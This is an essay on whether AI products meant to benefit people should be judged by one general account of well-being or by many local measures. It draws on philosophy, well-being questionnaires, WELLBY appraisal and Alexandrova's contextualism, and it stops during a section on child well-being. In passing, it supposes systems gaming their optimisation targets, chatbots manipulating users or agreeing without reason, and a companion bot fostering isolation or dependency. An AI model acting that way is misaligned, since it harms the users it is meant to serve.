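# One account of well-being or many specific measures as the target for AI systems meant to benefit people

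## What well-being is, and how a computer system can be made to pursue it

Well-being is how well a life is going for the person who lives it. Philosophers use the word in this broad sense, while in everyday speech it mostly refers to health. People who build social feeds and chatbots have begun to name it as their aim. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2018 that well-being should be the goal of AI (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2024, *Positive AI*). Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that companies offering large language models, the systems behind chatbots, should provide at least one mode optimized for users' long-term well-being. Before engineers can build a system to pursue this aim, someone has to decide what to measure.

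Suppose a nurse who works nights scrolls through a social feed on the bus, talks with a companion chatbot in the morning when everyone she knows is at work, and uses an app that coaches her to sleep during the day. The company behind the feed changes how it orders posts, and in the next survey she rates herself slightly more satisfied with her life. The chatbot eases her evenings off, and her score on a loneliness questionnaire drops. With the sleep app, she wakes rested more often, and her score on a general well-being index goes up. All three companies can truthfully say they have improved her well-being, but each has improved a different measure, and any one of these could easily have improved without the others. The chatbot might make her feel less lonely, so that she stops ringing her sister, or she might sleep better but like her life no more than before.

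### Theories of well-being

Which of these numbers matters depends partly on what well-being is. Philosophers usually divide theories of well-being into hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* covers all three and the standard objections to each.

Hedonists hold that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Friends, a degree and a good night's sleep are good for you only through the enjoyment they bring or the suffering they spare you. The view is appealing because it's hard to see how something could benefit you if you never enjoyed it. The standard objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that would give you any experience you liked, such as writing a great novel, without your knowing that you were plugged in. Nozick thought that plugging in for life would be a big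 mistake, because we want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them. Hedonists can reply that this intuition is useful but mistaken. People who chase pleasure directly tend to get less of it, so they do better if they care about other things. The dispute bears fairly directly on companion chatbots. If the nurse enjoys her conversations with one, a hedonist will count the enjoyment in full, whether or not the chatbot is really a friend.

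Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. This handles the experience machine, since someone who wants to write a novel doesn't get that by hallucinating it. Economists adopted the view for a more practical reason, which is that they could not observe people's pleasure but could infer a ranking of their preferences from their choices. The theory is convenient for software for the same reason, since clicks are choices too. But some desires seem worthless to satisfy. Derek Parfit imagined a free and unlimited supply of a drug that gives no pleasure but causes a very strong desire for itself every morning. If more satisfied desires always make a better life, you have reason to start taking it. Desire theorists usually respond by giving priority to desires about the shape of one's life as a whole, or to what a person would want if she were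 fully informed. They still have to account for John Rawls's example of a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns.

Objective list theories hold that certain things, commonly including knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Critics call this élitist because somebody has to write the list, and may end up telling a contented hermit that he is missing out on friends. One reply is a hybrid view, on which the listed goods benefit only people who also enjoy or want them. Another is to put autonomy on the list. A list theorist can also hold that friendship would be good for the hermit but that nobody should force it on him.

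Life satisfaction, a person's attitude towards her life as a whole, is somewhat separate from these families. Psychologists and economists did much to make it prominent, though the philosopher L. W. Sumner also built a theory of well-being around it. Mitchell and Alexandrova (2020), in *Well-Being and Pluralism*, explain that it is attractive because each respondent considers whatever she thinks relevant, so researchers need not decide what matters in a life. Critics doubt that people can add up so much information about their own lives when answering a survey, and suspect that culture partly shapes the answers.

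### From a theory to a score

None of these theories includes a way to measure well-being. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) points out that there is no tool for measuring pleasure, for example. Researchers therefore use proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for what they care about, and their choice of proxy tends to follow their theory. According to Mitchell and Alexandrova's survey of the field, researchers who equate well-being with happiness sample people's feelings, those who equate it with satisfied preferences look at income and consumption, and those interested in flourishing use questionnaires such as PERMA, named after positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment.

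Most of the evidence about feeds, chatbots and apps comes from questionnaires, which researchers build in much the same way. They start with a construct, the thing they mean to measure, such as loneliness. They then write items, which are short statements or questions that a lonely person should answer differently from someone who isn't lonely. They assign a number to each possible answer, and a person's score is the sum of the numbers for their answers. This score can fail to measure the construct accurately for many reasons.

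Reliability is how far a score is free of random noise. Researchers often check internal consistency using Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when people who answer high on one item also answer high on the others. They also give the same people the same questionnaire twice. The two checks can give different results. In *Modeling Bivariate Change in Individual Differences*, a study of personality and life satisfaction, a five-item life satisfaction scale had an alpha of 0.88 or 0.89 on each of four occasions, but the agreement of single items with themselves across the occasions was only 0.55 to 0.58. The lower figure isn't necessarily a fault, because people's lives change and a life satisfaction score that never moved would be useless for judging an app.

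Validity is the degree to which a score reflects what it is meant to measure, for a given use. A measure can easily be reliable without being valid. For example, software can count how often the nurse opens her feed with almost no error, but the count may depend mostly on how late her bus is. To test validity, researchers compare a score with other things that should rise or fall with it. *Supportive Text Messaging and Peer Support for Patients in the 6 Months*, a trial with people leaving psychiatric hospital, cites a correlation of −0.73 between a general well-being index and a depression scale. The two scores are strongly related, as they should be, but each accounts for only about half of the variation in the other (0.73² ≈ 0.53). Researchers dispute whether such overlap means that different scales measure one underlying thing.

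More valid measures of well-being are often harder to obtain. Gabriel and colleagues give the example of money, which is relatively easy to measure but often doesn't make people more satisfied with their lives.

### Five scales

A handful of questionnaires turn up again and again in studies of feeds, chatbots and apps.

| Scale | Items | What respondents rate | Range | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
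| Satisfaction with Life Scale (SWLS) | 5 | Agreement with statements about their life as a whole | 5–35 | Higher |
| WHO-5 Well-Being Index | 5 | How often in the last two weeks they felt cheerful, calm, active, rested on waking, and interested in daily life | 0–100 | Higher |
| Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9) | 9 | How often in the last two weeks they had symptoms of depression, such as little interest or pleasure in doing things | 0–27 | Lower |
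| Generalized Anxiety Disorder scale (GAD-7) | 7 | How often in the last two weeks they had symptoms of anxiety, such as worry they could not control | 0–21 | Lower |
| UCLA Loneliness Scale (Version 3) | 20 | How often they feel, for instance, that they lack companionship | 20–80 | Lower |

The Satisfaction with Life Scale is the most general of the five. Its items include "I am satisfied with my life" and "the conditions of my life are excellent", and none mentions health, money or friends. The scale leaves these out deliberately so that respondents can weigh the different parts of their lives however they choose (Diener, *Satisfaction with Life Scale*).

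The WHO-5 measures recent feeling and energy. Each item earns 0 to 5 points, and multiplying the total by four gives a score from 0 to 100 (World Health Organization, 2024). A score below 50 suggests poor mental well-being and is a reason to look further. Because there are only five items, a change in one answer can shift the score substantially. Suppose the nurse starts with 11 raw points, which gives her a score of 44. The sleep app then moves her answer to "I woke up feeling fresh and rested" from "some of the time" to "most of the time", which adds three raw points. Her score rises to 56, above the threshold, though her other four answers are unchanged.

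The PHQ-9 and the GAD-7 come from medicine, and clinicians interpret their scores using fixed thresholds. On the PHQ-9, scores of 5, 10, 15 and 20 mark the start of mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe depression. *Evaluation of the Teaching Recovery Techniques community-based intervention for unaccompanied refugee youth*, a trial protocol that uses the scale, treats a change of 5 points as clinically relevant. It also cites evidence that a threshold of 10 correctly identifies 71% to 87% of people with major depression and 88% to 95% of people without it. The University of Washington's (2017) scoring instructions for the GAD-7 give thresholds of 5, 10 and 15 for mild, moderate and severe anxiety. When time is short, researchers often use the PHQ-4, which combines two items from each scale. McGill University's *Anxiety & Depression (PHQ-4)* warns that a high score is a reason for further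 inquiry and not a diagnosis. All of these scales measure symptoms, so a score of zero does not show whether someone likes her life.

The UCLA Loneliness Scale includes both negatively worded questions and positively worded ones, such as "How often do you feel close to people?", which are scored in reverse. *Hikikomori in the Middle East*, a study of social withdrawal, gaming and loneliness, cites evidence that the scale is valid: scores correlate with other loneliness measures and with people's reports of how adequate their relationships are. A three-item version for large surveys correlates at 0.82 with the full scale, according to *Psychometric evaluation of the Perceived Stress Scale (PSS-10) in Ecuadorian adults*.

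A point on the GAD-7 and a point on the WHO-5 represent different amounts, so researchers compare effects across scales by dividing each change by the standard deviation (SD), the typical spread of scores between people. If WHO-5 scores in a group have an SD of 20, a gain of 4 points is a gain of 0.2 SD.

### How a system pursues a number

Engineers already optimize feeds and chatbots for measurable quantities. A typical feed predicts how likely a user is to click on, watch or like each available post, and puts the posts with the highest predictions first. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) recounts that early recommendation algorithms aggressively optimized for clicks, views and likes. Chatbot developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people choose which of two candidate replies they prefer, and training makes replies like the preferred one more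 likely. In both cases engineers choose the quantity, and the optimization finds whatever raises it, including things the engineers never thought of.

A well-being measure can serve as a target, a check or a limit. If a well-being score replaced clicks as the target, the system would maximize that score. A check is a measure people use to judge the system afterwards. The company behind the nurse's chatbot might train it on user ratings, survey a sample of users about loneliness every three months, and change or withdraw the product if the results were bad. The loneliness scores would never be used in training. A limit is a level below which the system may not let the measure fall. The feed might be designed to maximize clicks as long as its users' average WHO-5 score stayed above 50.

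The same questionnaire can serve one of these uses first and another later. Anderson and colleagues suggest asking willing users how they are doing days or weeks after a conversation. Developers would at first use the answers only to evaluate the model, then train on them where the measures had proved valid. Anderson and colleagues also want explicit limits on certain failures, such as manipulation and unjustified agreement, whatever else the training rewards.

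This is hard in practice because the signals that are cheapest to collect are the wrong ones. A company can record clicks, viewing time and the length of a conversation for almost nothing. A thumbs-up takes the user a second, but it records whether the reply pleased her, before anyone knows whether it did her any good. Learning about loneliness or life satisfaction requires asking people. Van der Maden and colleagues write that self-report seems to be the best way to measure well-being and that research has not established that behavioural data can replace it, but that a platform that keeps interrupting people with questions about their lives will annoy them. Self-report also yields much less data. The nurse may click hundreds of times in a week, whereas the WHO-5 covers two weeks at a time, so it can yield at most 26 separate readings a year, and only if she answers.

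Anderson and colleagues list some ways to narrow the gap. Developers can score each reply for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as inviting the user to see another person's side. They can train a second model to predict the outcome from part of a conversation. Or they can compare whole conversations using what users report later. This last option is the most expensive and the only one of the three that measures the outcome directly.

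A follow-up survey still doesn't show what caused the change. If the nurse's score rises in the month she installs the sleep app, the reason may be that the hospital moved her to day shifts. Researchers deal with this by randomly assigning some people to use the app and comparing them with the rest, since in a large enough sample shift changes should be about equally common in both groups.

Even if a company does all of this properly and has a good measure, the measure tends to stop being a good one once it becomes a target. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart.

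There are three main positions on what systems meant to benefit people should aim at. Some favour a general account, which is one theory or measure of well-being for every person and every use. Engineers would then judge a nurse's feed, chatbot and sleep app by the same standard. Others favour local measures, each built and tested for one kind of person, purpose or setting, so her sleep app would be judged by how well she sleeps and her chatbot by something closer to loneliness. A third group favours a profile, which is a set of scores on several goods, and would let the nurse decide how much each one counts.

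## The case for one general account of well-being

The simplest reason to want one standard is that the nurse's feed, chatbot and sleep app all affect the same life. If each product has its own measure, nobody is responsible for their combined effect.

### Theory first, then measurement

Many philosophers add that the standard has to come from a theory. They think philosophers should work out which things are good for people in themselves, and why, and scientists should then find out what causes those things and how to measure them. Fumagalli (2022) calls this the theory-based approach in *A Reformed Division of Labor for the Science of Well-Being*. He quotes the philosopher Nicole Hassoun, who thinks scientists should begin with a well-justified theory and then turn it into a measure that suits their purpose.

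Without a theory of well-being, researchers can't always tell which measure to believe, even with more data. They could give people several questionnaires, see which scores rise with health, income and friendship, and keep the ones that behave as expected, but the remaining measures can still disagree. Moorhouse, Plant and Houlden of the Happier Lives Institute, which researches cost-effective ways to make people better off, note that a high income raises life satisfaction more than it raises day-to-day happiness. So an app that helped people earn more would probably look better in a life satisfaction survey than in a survey of moods, even if both surveys were sound. Choosing between them requires deciding whether it matters more how people feel or how they judge their lives, which is a philosophical question.

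Fumagalli's example is the U-index, which Daniel Kahneman and Alan Krueger proposed as a basis for judging policies. It measures the share of their time that people spend in an unpleasant state. You could measure this perfectly and still not know how well anyone's life was going, because very few people think their well-being consists only of having pleasant rather than unpleasant states. The parents of a new baby might score very badly on the U-index in what they later call the best year of their lives. Researchers who choose this measure are more or less accepting hedonism, whether or not they realize it.

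### One unit for every trade-off

A more practical argument is that the people who build these systems already trade one good against another. A company with a feed, a chatbot and a sleep app has to divide a limited number of engineers among them. Designers have to decide whether a chatbot should keep talking with the nurse at noon, when she ought to be asleep, or wind the conversation down. Either choice puts some relative value on companionship and sleep. If nobody writes that value down, it stays implicit in a staffing plan or the training code, where it's hard to challenge.

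Hersch, in *No Theory-Free Lunches in Well-Being Policy*, makes the same point about governments. A minister of health and a minister of education can each get by without asking how their work compares with the other's. The prime minister has to divide a budget between them, and doing that with any concern for people's well-being requires some view of well-being overall. Hersch accepts that most policy decisions aren't made at this level, and presumably most software decisions aren't either.

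The best-developed unit for such comparisons is the WELLBY, short for well-being-adjusted life year. One WELLBY is a change of one point in life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year. The score comes from a single survey question about how satisfied people are with their lives nowadays, not from the five-item Satisfaction with Life Scale. Academics at the London School of Economics developed the method, according to OECD's *The WELLBY well-being valuation method in the United Kingdom*. In a project described in LSE's *Placing wellbeing at the centre of government decision making*, some economists there equate the value of a policy with citizens' well-being, as measured by self-reported life satisfaction.

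HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) explains how British officials should use WELLBYs to compare ways of spending public money. They first need a sound estimate of how much a policy changes life satisfaction and for how long, since an effect lasting six months counts half as much as the same effect lasting a year. They then multiply by £13,000 per WELLBY, in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. According to HACT's *Measuring life satisfaction*, the low figure comes from the value the government already puts on a year of life in good health, and the high figure from research on how income affects life satisfaction. If a randomized trial found that a policy raised participants' life satisfaction by 0.2 points for two years, the benefit would be 0.2 × £13,000 = £2,600 per person per year.

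Officials can also compare programmes by their cost per WELLBY, without putting a monetary value on the benefits. In one of the Treasury's illustrations, a support programme costs £2,000 per patient and raises life satisfaction by an average of 0.63 points over a year, or about £3,200 per WELLBY. A group programme costs £550 per patient and raises it by 0.55 points, or £1,000 per WELLBY. The group programme helps each patient slightly less, but the same budget would produce about three times as much well-being. The Scottish Government has used WELLBYs in an evaluation of its work on child poverty, to value the benefits of moving from unemployment into a job beyond the extra income.

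Part of the method's appeal is that it doesn't rely on people's predictions, whereas asking them what they would pay for something does. HM Treasury points out that people can be wrong about what will make them happy. A company that ranks posts by clicks relies on similar guesses by its users.

The WELLBY remains in the government's current appraisal manual, HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)*, but officials still have to look up its value in the 2021 guidance. In June 2026 an MP asked the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, whether she planned to update that guidance. She did not commit to doing so in her answer, which appears in Westminster Brief's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026). The ONS, the UK's national statistics office, tracks national well-being with a dashboard of 60 measures and has never reduced it to one number. Life satisfaction is one of the seven measures in its headline set.

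### A worked example

Suppose a company can build only one of two features. The first, a change to its feed, would raise the life satisfaction of 5 million users by 0.02 points each for a year. The second, a sleep programme, would raise the life satisfaction of 100,000 users by 0.3 points each for a year.

- Feed: 0.02 × 5,000,000 = 100,000 WELLBYs
- Sleep programme: 0.3 × 100,000 = 30,000 WELLBYs

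The feed comes out ahead by more than three to one, although hardly anyone would notice the change. An average gain of 0.02 points is equivalent to one user in fifty going up by a single point while the rest stay the same.

The comparison assumes that points add up, so that 0.02 points for each of fifteen people are worth the same as 0.3 points for one. It also assumes that going from 8 to 9 is worth as much as going from 3 to 4, and that averaging different people's scores makes sense, which researchers dispute. If most of the people in the sleep programme start with scores of 3 or 4, many of us would want to build it first. The company could give extra weight to gains at the bottom of the scale. HM Treasury lets officials do something similar with money, by counting an extra pound as worth more to a poorer household. But the company would have to base the weight on a view about fairness,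 because it can't be derived from the scores.

The result also depends on how long the effects last. If the benefit of the feed change wore off after three and a half months but the benefit of the sleep programme lasted all year, the sleep programme would come out slightly ahead.

Measurement is probably a bigger problem. If life satisfaction scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, a trial would need about 157,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.02 points at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a difference of 0.3 points would take only about 700 in each group. A large platform could recruit 314,000 people, but a slight difference between the groups in who answers the survey could easily produce a gap of 0.02 by itself. HM Treasury also has less confidence in estimates of how life satisfaction responds to marginal changes, such as a few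 more trips to the cinema, than in estimates for real changes in a person's situation, and most changes to a feed are closer to the marginal kind.

Comparing a feed with a sleep programme also goes against official advice. HM Treasury tells officials to use summary figures such as benefit-cost ratios only to compare different ways of meeting the same objective, and never to rely on one such figure alone. This is awkward for defenders of a common measure of well-being, who wanted it for exactly this kind of comparison. They can reply that the company still has to choose. The Treasury's caution is a good reason not to decide by calculation alone, but companionship and sleep are no easier to compare without a calculation.

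### Harm that moves out of sight

Improving a narrow measure can also do damage that the measure doesn't detect. Suppose engineers train the sleep app only to improve the nurse's sleep. The app might discourage whatever keeps her up during the day, including a weekly lunch that is the only time she sees her sister. She would sleep better but see less of her family, and the company would find out only about the sleep. A loneliness scale might pick up the loss, but only if someone at the sleep company thought to use one. Adding scales as problems come to light isn't much of a solution, because some part of her life will always be unmeasured. If the company asks about her life as a whole, she can take into account whatever has changed. HM Treasury recommends well-being measures partly to evaluate the side effects of policies that aim at something else.

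This could happen, but only field evidence can show how often it does. A general score may also miss the harm for some time. The Treasury cites evidence that people with supportive friends and family suffer less when they lose their jobs. If the nurse has let those relationships lapse, she may feel no worse until she needs them, and her answers before then would show nothing wrong.

### Two ways round the old dispute

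The argument so far assumes that there is a general account to use. Philosophers have failed to agree on one for thousands of years, so some have looked for an account that people on different sides could share.

Hersch thinks a general account of well-being needs a theory of what well-being is. In Hersch's view, nobody has produced an account that covers well-being overall, gives useful guidance and relies on no such theory. Daniel Haybron and Valerie Tiberius, for example, suggest that governments should go by what people value for their own lives, since people tend not to be radically mistaken about it. Hersch objects that you can't know how often people are mistaken without some independent idea of what is good for them.

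Hersch therefore takes from each traditional theory only what its supporters are most committed to. Hedonists, and others who think well-being is all in the mind, hold that nothing can make your life better unless it affects your experience. Desire theorists hold that you must endorse the thing, or approve of it in some way. For objective list theorists, Hersch settles on the requirement that the thing really happened. Combined, these requirements define well-being as endorsed veridical experiences, or experiences of real things that the person approves of. Hersch compares this to three friends deciding what to watch on television. Amy likes basketball because it has a ball, Ben likes tennis because there is no physical contact, and Casey likes relay racing because it is a team sport. They can all agree on volleyball, which has all three features.

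The account applies fairly clearly to the nurse's chatbot. Her conversations with it count towards her well-being if she enjoys them, is glad to have them and knows she is talking to software, but any enjoyment that comes from falsely believing the chatbot misses her while she is at work doesn't count.

The drawback of the compromise is that a good has to pass every test. Hedonists must stop counting pleasant illusions as goods, and list theorists must stop counting things the person doesn't care for. Hersch accepts, for instance, that a researcher is no better off if her work leads to a cure and she never hears about it. This may be tolerable, since Hersch offers the account as a useful guide for policy and doesn't claim that it is true. The bigger problem for an engineer is that nobody has a good measure of this kind of well-being yet, as Hersch admits. Hersch guesses that the best measure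 will be an index with a part for each requirement. Someone would then have to weight the parts, and a questionnaire can't easily establish whether a person's beliefs about her life are true.

Gavran Miloš (2026), in *Capabilitarian Well-Being and the Limits of Contextualism*, instead uses the capability approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum. This approach distinguishes functionings, which are things a person actually does or is, such as being healthy or educated, from capabilities, which are her real opportunities to achieve them. Building a school doesn't give girls the capability to get an education if their families won't let them attend.

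Ingrid Robeyns, another capability theorist, would let people in each setting decide democratically which capabilities matter there. Gavran Miloš objects that this leaves no basis for criticizing a bad decision. A society that saw no value in political participation, for example, would leave it off the list. Gavran Miloš starts instead from what is bad for everyone, such as chronic pain, coercion, social isolation and extreme dependency. If isolation is always bad for people, she argues, then the capability for affiliation, or having relationships with others, is always good for them, even if family life takes different forms in different places.

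An engineer could use her account more easily than Hersch's, at least for setting limits. For example, a company could refuse to release any companion chatbot that left its users isolated or extremely dependent on it, however satisfied they said they were. The account is much less useful for weighing one good against another. An engineer who knows that isolation and chronic pain are both bad still doesn't know how much sleep it is worth losing to see a friend. Capabilities are also hard to observe. The chatbot's logs may show that the nurse talked to it all Tuesday morning, but not whether she could have seen a friend instead.

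One can also accept the universal harms without accepting the rest of the theory. Sebastian Östlund would rule out ways of life that involve exploitation or physical abuse, but does not list what is good. Gavran Miloš replies that anyone who rules these out must already think some capabilities are non-negotiable. That may be true, but a short list of things to avoid falls far short of a complete account of a good life.

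### Choosing a theory

A company persuaded by these arguments would still have to pick an account. Fumagalli thinks critics exaggerate how much agreement this requires. Hedonists value health because it makes life more pleasant and desire theorists value it because people want it, but both will normally favour a programme that makes people healthier. Moorhouse and colleagues likewise point out that someone who is happy, successful, wise and loved is doing well on every plausible theory.

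For many products this is enough. But a common currency is meant for trade-offs between goods, and agreeing that health and happiness are both good doesn't settle how much of one to give up for the other. Fumagalli concedes that such disagreements can seriously complicate trade-offs, but replies that every other approach faces them too. That's fair, but defenders of a single unit proposed it as a way to make those trade-offs. His own position is also milder than the one he starts from, since he allows researchers to draw on several theories at once when they need to.

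### Adaptation

With life satisfaction, each person supplies her own weights, which might seem to solve this problem. The standard objection is that people adapt to their circumstances, including bad ones.

Some kinds of adaptation do not weaken the case for a general account of well-being. HM Treasury cites evidence that people get used to promotions, divorce, and changes in income beyond what they need for the basics. If a benefit has worn off, a good measure should show it. The WELLBY can do this because it accounts for both the size of a change and how long it lasts. People also do not adapt to everything. Those who lose their jobs stay less satisfied for as long as they are out of work, and people don't seem to get used to noise.

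Cases in which people's standards have changed are harder to deal with. Nussbaum discusses women whose societies expect them to do all the housework, go without an education, and eat after the rest of the family, which often leaves them hungry. Some of these women may not want anything else. If one of them rates her life 8 out of 10, she may be sincere, but few of us would conclude that her life is going well. Software could have a similar effect without anyone intending it. If the chatbot gradually convinced the nurse that night workers shouldn't expect to have friends, her satisfaction might well go up. Michael Plant calls the extreme version of this problem automaximisation. If life satisfaction is all there is to well-being, you could make your life go as well as possible just by choosing trivially easy aims, such as having hair.

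Defenders of a general account can reasonably reply that to say these women have adapted to bad conditions, you need some view of what good conditions would be, and it can't simply be the view that prevails where they live. Fumagalli and Gavran Miloš both conclude that adaptation makes a general account more necessary, because researchers need one to correct what people report. But once researchers may overrule people's own ratings, they can no longer take the value of a feature directly from a survey, and the WELLBY loses much of its simplicity. One workable compromise would be to keep life satisfaction as the unit and treat the universal harms as limits, so that no amount of reported satisfaction could make up for isolation or dependency.

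### What an engineer would measure

Critics also complain that philosophers build their theories with little thought for whether anyone could measure what they describe. Fumagalli responds by separating what well-being is from which measure is most convenient. It is usually easier to find out what people actually prefer than what they would prefer if they were well informed, but that doesn't mean researchers should go by actual preferences, which often rest on false information. A rough measure of informed preferences may be more useful than an exact measure of actual ones, and the same reasoning would apply to using clicks as a measure.

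A theory can thus rule out a measure even when it can't recommend one. Hersch thinks usefulness comes in degrees, and that an account that only rules out options gives policymakers some guidance, though not much.

For anything more positive, engineers would probably have to fall back on something like the Treasury's life satisfaction question. In a large, year-long trial, the question could help a company decide whether to keep a companion chatbot on the market. It is almost useless for deciding which of two replies the chatbot should give the nurse tonight, because a single reply will hardly ever change how satisfied she is with her life. For that, engineers need a measure that responds within hours or days. Someone who believes in a general account can accept such a measure, provided the company keeps checking it against life satisfaction.

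## The case for separate measures fitted to each use

Someone who wants every product judged ultimately by life satisfaction can still accept that a sleep app needs its own questionnaire. Supporters of local measures go further and think that a measure built for one kind of person and one purpose can be a perfectly good measure of well-being without any single general theory behind it. The Cambridge philosopher of science Anna Alexandrova makes the fullest argument for this in *A Philosophy for the Science of Well-Being* (2017).

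### Value aptness

Alexandrova came to the subject through an argument among psychologists over whether to measure moment-to-moment feelings or life satisfaction. The two methods gave different results even for how painful a colonoscopy was overall. In *Is there a single concept of well-being?*, Alexandrova recalls deciding that the two camps were studying different things rather than disagreeing about measurement. The important question was how each of those things related to well-being, because the same researchers were urging governments and businesses to act on their findings.

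Alexandrova first supported the theory-first approach. She changed her mind because philosophers have no single theory to offer, and because scientists need a definition simple enough to use and tied to something they can observe. She calls research value-apt when its measures are clearly related to well-being itself. McClimans (2019), reviewing Alexandrova's *A Philosophy for the Science of Well-Being*, divides the problem into how a given project should define well-being, how it should measure it, and how the science can stay objective.

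You also can't tell whether a finding is value-apt without knowing whose well-being it concerns and what people plan to do with it. Alexandrova's example is the finding that mental illness hinders well-being more than poverty does. If the researchers had measured well-being mainly by asking about mood, the result would be much less surprising, and a government would be unwise to cut its housing budget because of it.

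### Who is asking, and why

The book's main example is a pregnant woman called Masha, who slips on an icy pavement. A stranger asks how she is doing and can fairly conclude that she is fine, so long as she isn't in much pain and can get home. A close friend asks the same question in private, wanting to know whether she is depressed and whether she is living the life she hoped for, and concludes that she is not doing well. A social worker finds that she has money and people to rely on, and is satisfied. Masha's life hasn't changed between these conversations, but the standard for doing well seems to change, and so do the things that count towards it.

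Professionals differ in much the same way. A development economist might count the nurse as doing well because she has a steady wage and a clinic nearby. Her doctor would want to know about her health, and a good friend would ask about her sister. Fletcher (2019), in *Against contextualism about prudential discourse*, sets out three ways of reading this variety, which Alexandrova distinguishes in her book:

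- **Circumscription.** "Well-being" properly means how someone's life is going all things considered. The friend is talking about Masha's well-being, and the stranger and the social worker are using the word loosely or wrongly.
- **Differential realization.** "Well-being" always means the same thing, but different facts make it true that someone has it. For a person with depression it might come down to emotional balance, and for someone in deep poverty to basic medicine and schooling.
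- **Contextualism.** The meaning itself changes. An economist and a psychiatrist who both say that someone is doing well may be attributing different states to her.

Alexandrova favours contextualism. She and Mitchell point out that supporters of circumscription must explain why so many doctors, economists and ordinary speakers misuse a common word. Their objection to differential realization is that the overarching concept of well-being, if there is one, is too thin to use for judging how a person is doing until someone has specified what counts. Contextualists hold that the setting supplies this missing part of the meaning. Alexandrova stresses in an interview summarized by CRASSH, a Cambridge research centre, that this doesn't make well-being a matter of taste. The stranger would be wrong, for example, to call Masha fine if she had broken her knee.

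### Meaning and measurement

Fletcher thinks contextualism wrongly implies that people talk past each other. Suppose the stranger later tells the friend that Masha is doing OK. If the two of them mean different things, the friend should be able to reply, "Yes, and she is not doing OK." But people don't talk like that. The friend would say no, she looks miserable and her partner has just lost a job, and the stranger would explain that she was all right physically. Fletcher concludes that they were both discussing Masha's well-being but attending to different aspects of it. Hawkins (2019), in *Diversity of Meaning and the Value of a Concept*, doubts that the stranger was asking about well-being at all. Hawkins thinks the stranger wanted to know whether Masha needed help, and "OK" meant that the stranger had no further duty to give it.

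These are good objections to the claim that the word "well-being" changes its meaning from one context to another, but they barely weaken the claim that researchers need different measures in different settings. Alexandrova herself says in an interview, 3:16's *On the Science of Wellbeing*, that the need for many constructs follows from contextualism, but that one can accept that need without being a contextualist.

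Fletcher's own view gives engineers all the variety in measures they need, since it allows researchers to study one aspect of well-being, the means to it, or a single group such as children. Fletcher compares the social worker to an electrician who checks the wiring in expectant parents' homes and reports that a flat is safe. The electrician would admit, if asked, that the flat might still have a loose window. But checking the wiring doesn't require an index of general safety. A company can likewise use a measure of loneliness for its companion chatbot and a measure of rest for its sleep app, whatever the word "well-being" means.

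The dispute about meaning does have one practical consequence. If Fletcher is right, all the aspects form one complete list, and every good local measure covers part of it. Östlund (2024), in *Well-Being Contextualism and Capabilities*, shows that contextualists are committed to a looser view, on which one setting may concern goods A and B and another B and C, with no master list that includes all three. That makes it harder to say what to check a local measure against.

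Hawkins illustrates this worry with a hypothetical case in which social workers say that an expectant mother has well-being if she has enough money and people to support her. They presumably adopted this standard because mothers who lack these things tend to do badly. If that stopped being true, the standard would need to change, and only people who still had an idea of how a mother's life was going overall could see this. Similarly, better sleep is sensible for the sleep app to measure as long as people who sleep better are generally better off for it, and someone at the company should be asking whether they are. That person needs the broad concept of a life going well, but doesn't need to have chosen between hedonism and its rivals.

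### Why a theory doesn't produce a questionnaire

Alexandrova thinks theories of well-being lack bridge principles, which are rules connecting a theory's abstract terms to things a researcher can observe. If she is right, supporters of a general account can't count on the right theory to tell each company what to measure. One of her examples is the QUALEFFO, a quality of life questionnaire for people with fractured vertebrae. Suppose well-being consists in getting what you would want if you were fully informed. You would have to derive roughly the questions the QUALEFFO asks from that definition and some facts about spinal fractures. She calls the belief that theories can produce measures this way the vending machine view, a phrase she borrows from the philosopher Nancy Cartwright. On this view, you put in the facts about a case and get out a measure.

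McClimans agrees that the idea is hopeless but thinks the book doesn't explain how researchers build such questionnaires in enough detail for readers to see why. The WHO-5 is a fairly clear example of the difficulty. Hedonists, desire theorists and list theorists can all approve of its question about waking rested, but none of their theories implies that the question should make up a fifth of the score, that two weeks is the right period to ask about, or that the question works for a nurse who wakes at four in the afternoon.

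Philosophers' standards make this worse. When somebody finds a counterexample to a theory of well-being, its defenders accept the odd result, add a complication, or combine the theory with a rival. In *What to expect when you are theorising well-being?*, Alexandrova complains that they never just limit the theory to some important cases where it works. These responses make the theories harder to refute and harder to turn into measures.

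She would keep the general theories as toolboxes of useful concepts, such as preferences, emotions and capabilities. But she thinks a middle level is missing between these theories and the questionnaires. Physics has the same two extremes, with materials science between them.

### Children as the worked case

A mid-level theory fills this gap with an account of well-being for a particular purpose, a particular kind of person, or both. It might cover refugees, people with psychosis, or those who care for the chronically ill. Alexandrova's own example is a theory for children, which she developed with Ramesh Raghavan.

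Raghavan and Alexandrova, in *Toward a Theory of Child Well-Being*, begin by testing the general theories of well-being. They require that a theory treat childhood as important in itself, not merely as preparation for adulthood. Hedonism does badly because children's feelings can be a poor guide to how well they are doing. Visitors to orphanages are often struck by how calm the children are, but the children have stopped crying because nobody comes when they do. They may not be distressed, yet they are missing the only years in which people can properly learn to trust and to communicate. A toddler in the middle of a tantrum may be doing very well. Desire theories assume that a person can form, rank and revise goals, which small children can't. Asking what a child would, as an adult, want her childhood to have been like would make her well-being as a child depend entirely on those later preferences.

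More promising is Richard Kraut's developmentalism, a descendant of Aristotle's ethics, on which living things do well by developing and enjoying their powers at each stage of life. The trouble is that people have many powers, including the power to kill and the power to pick their noses, and Kraut relies on common sense to say which ones are worth developing. Raghavan and Alexandrova add what specialists know about children and arrive at two conditions. A child is doing well to the extent that she

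1. develops the capacities, suited to her stage, that would equip her for a successful future in her environment, and
2. engages with the world as children do, with curiosity, spontaneity and emotional security.

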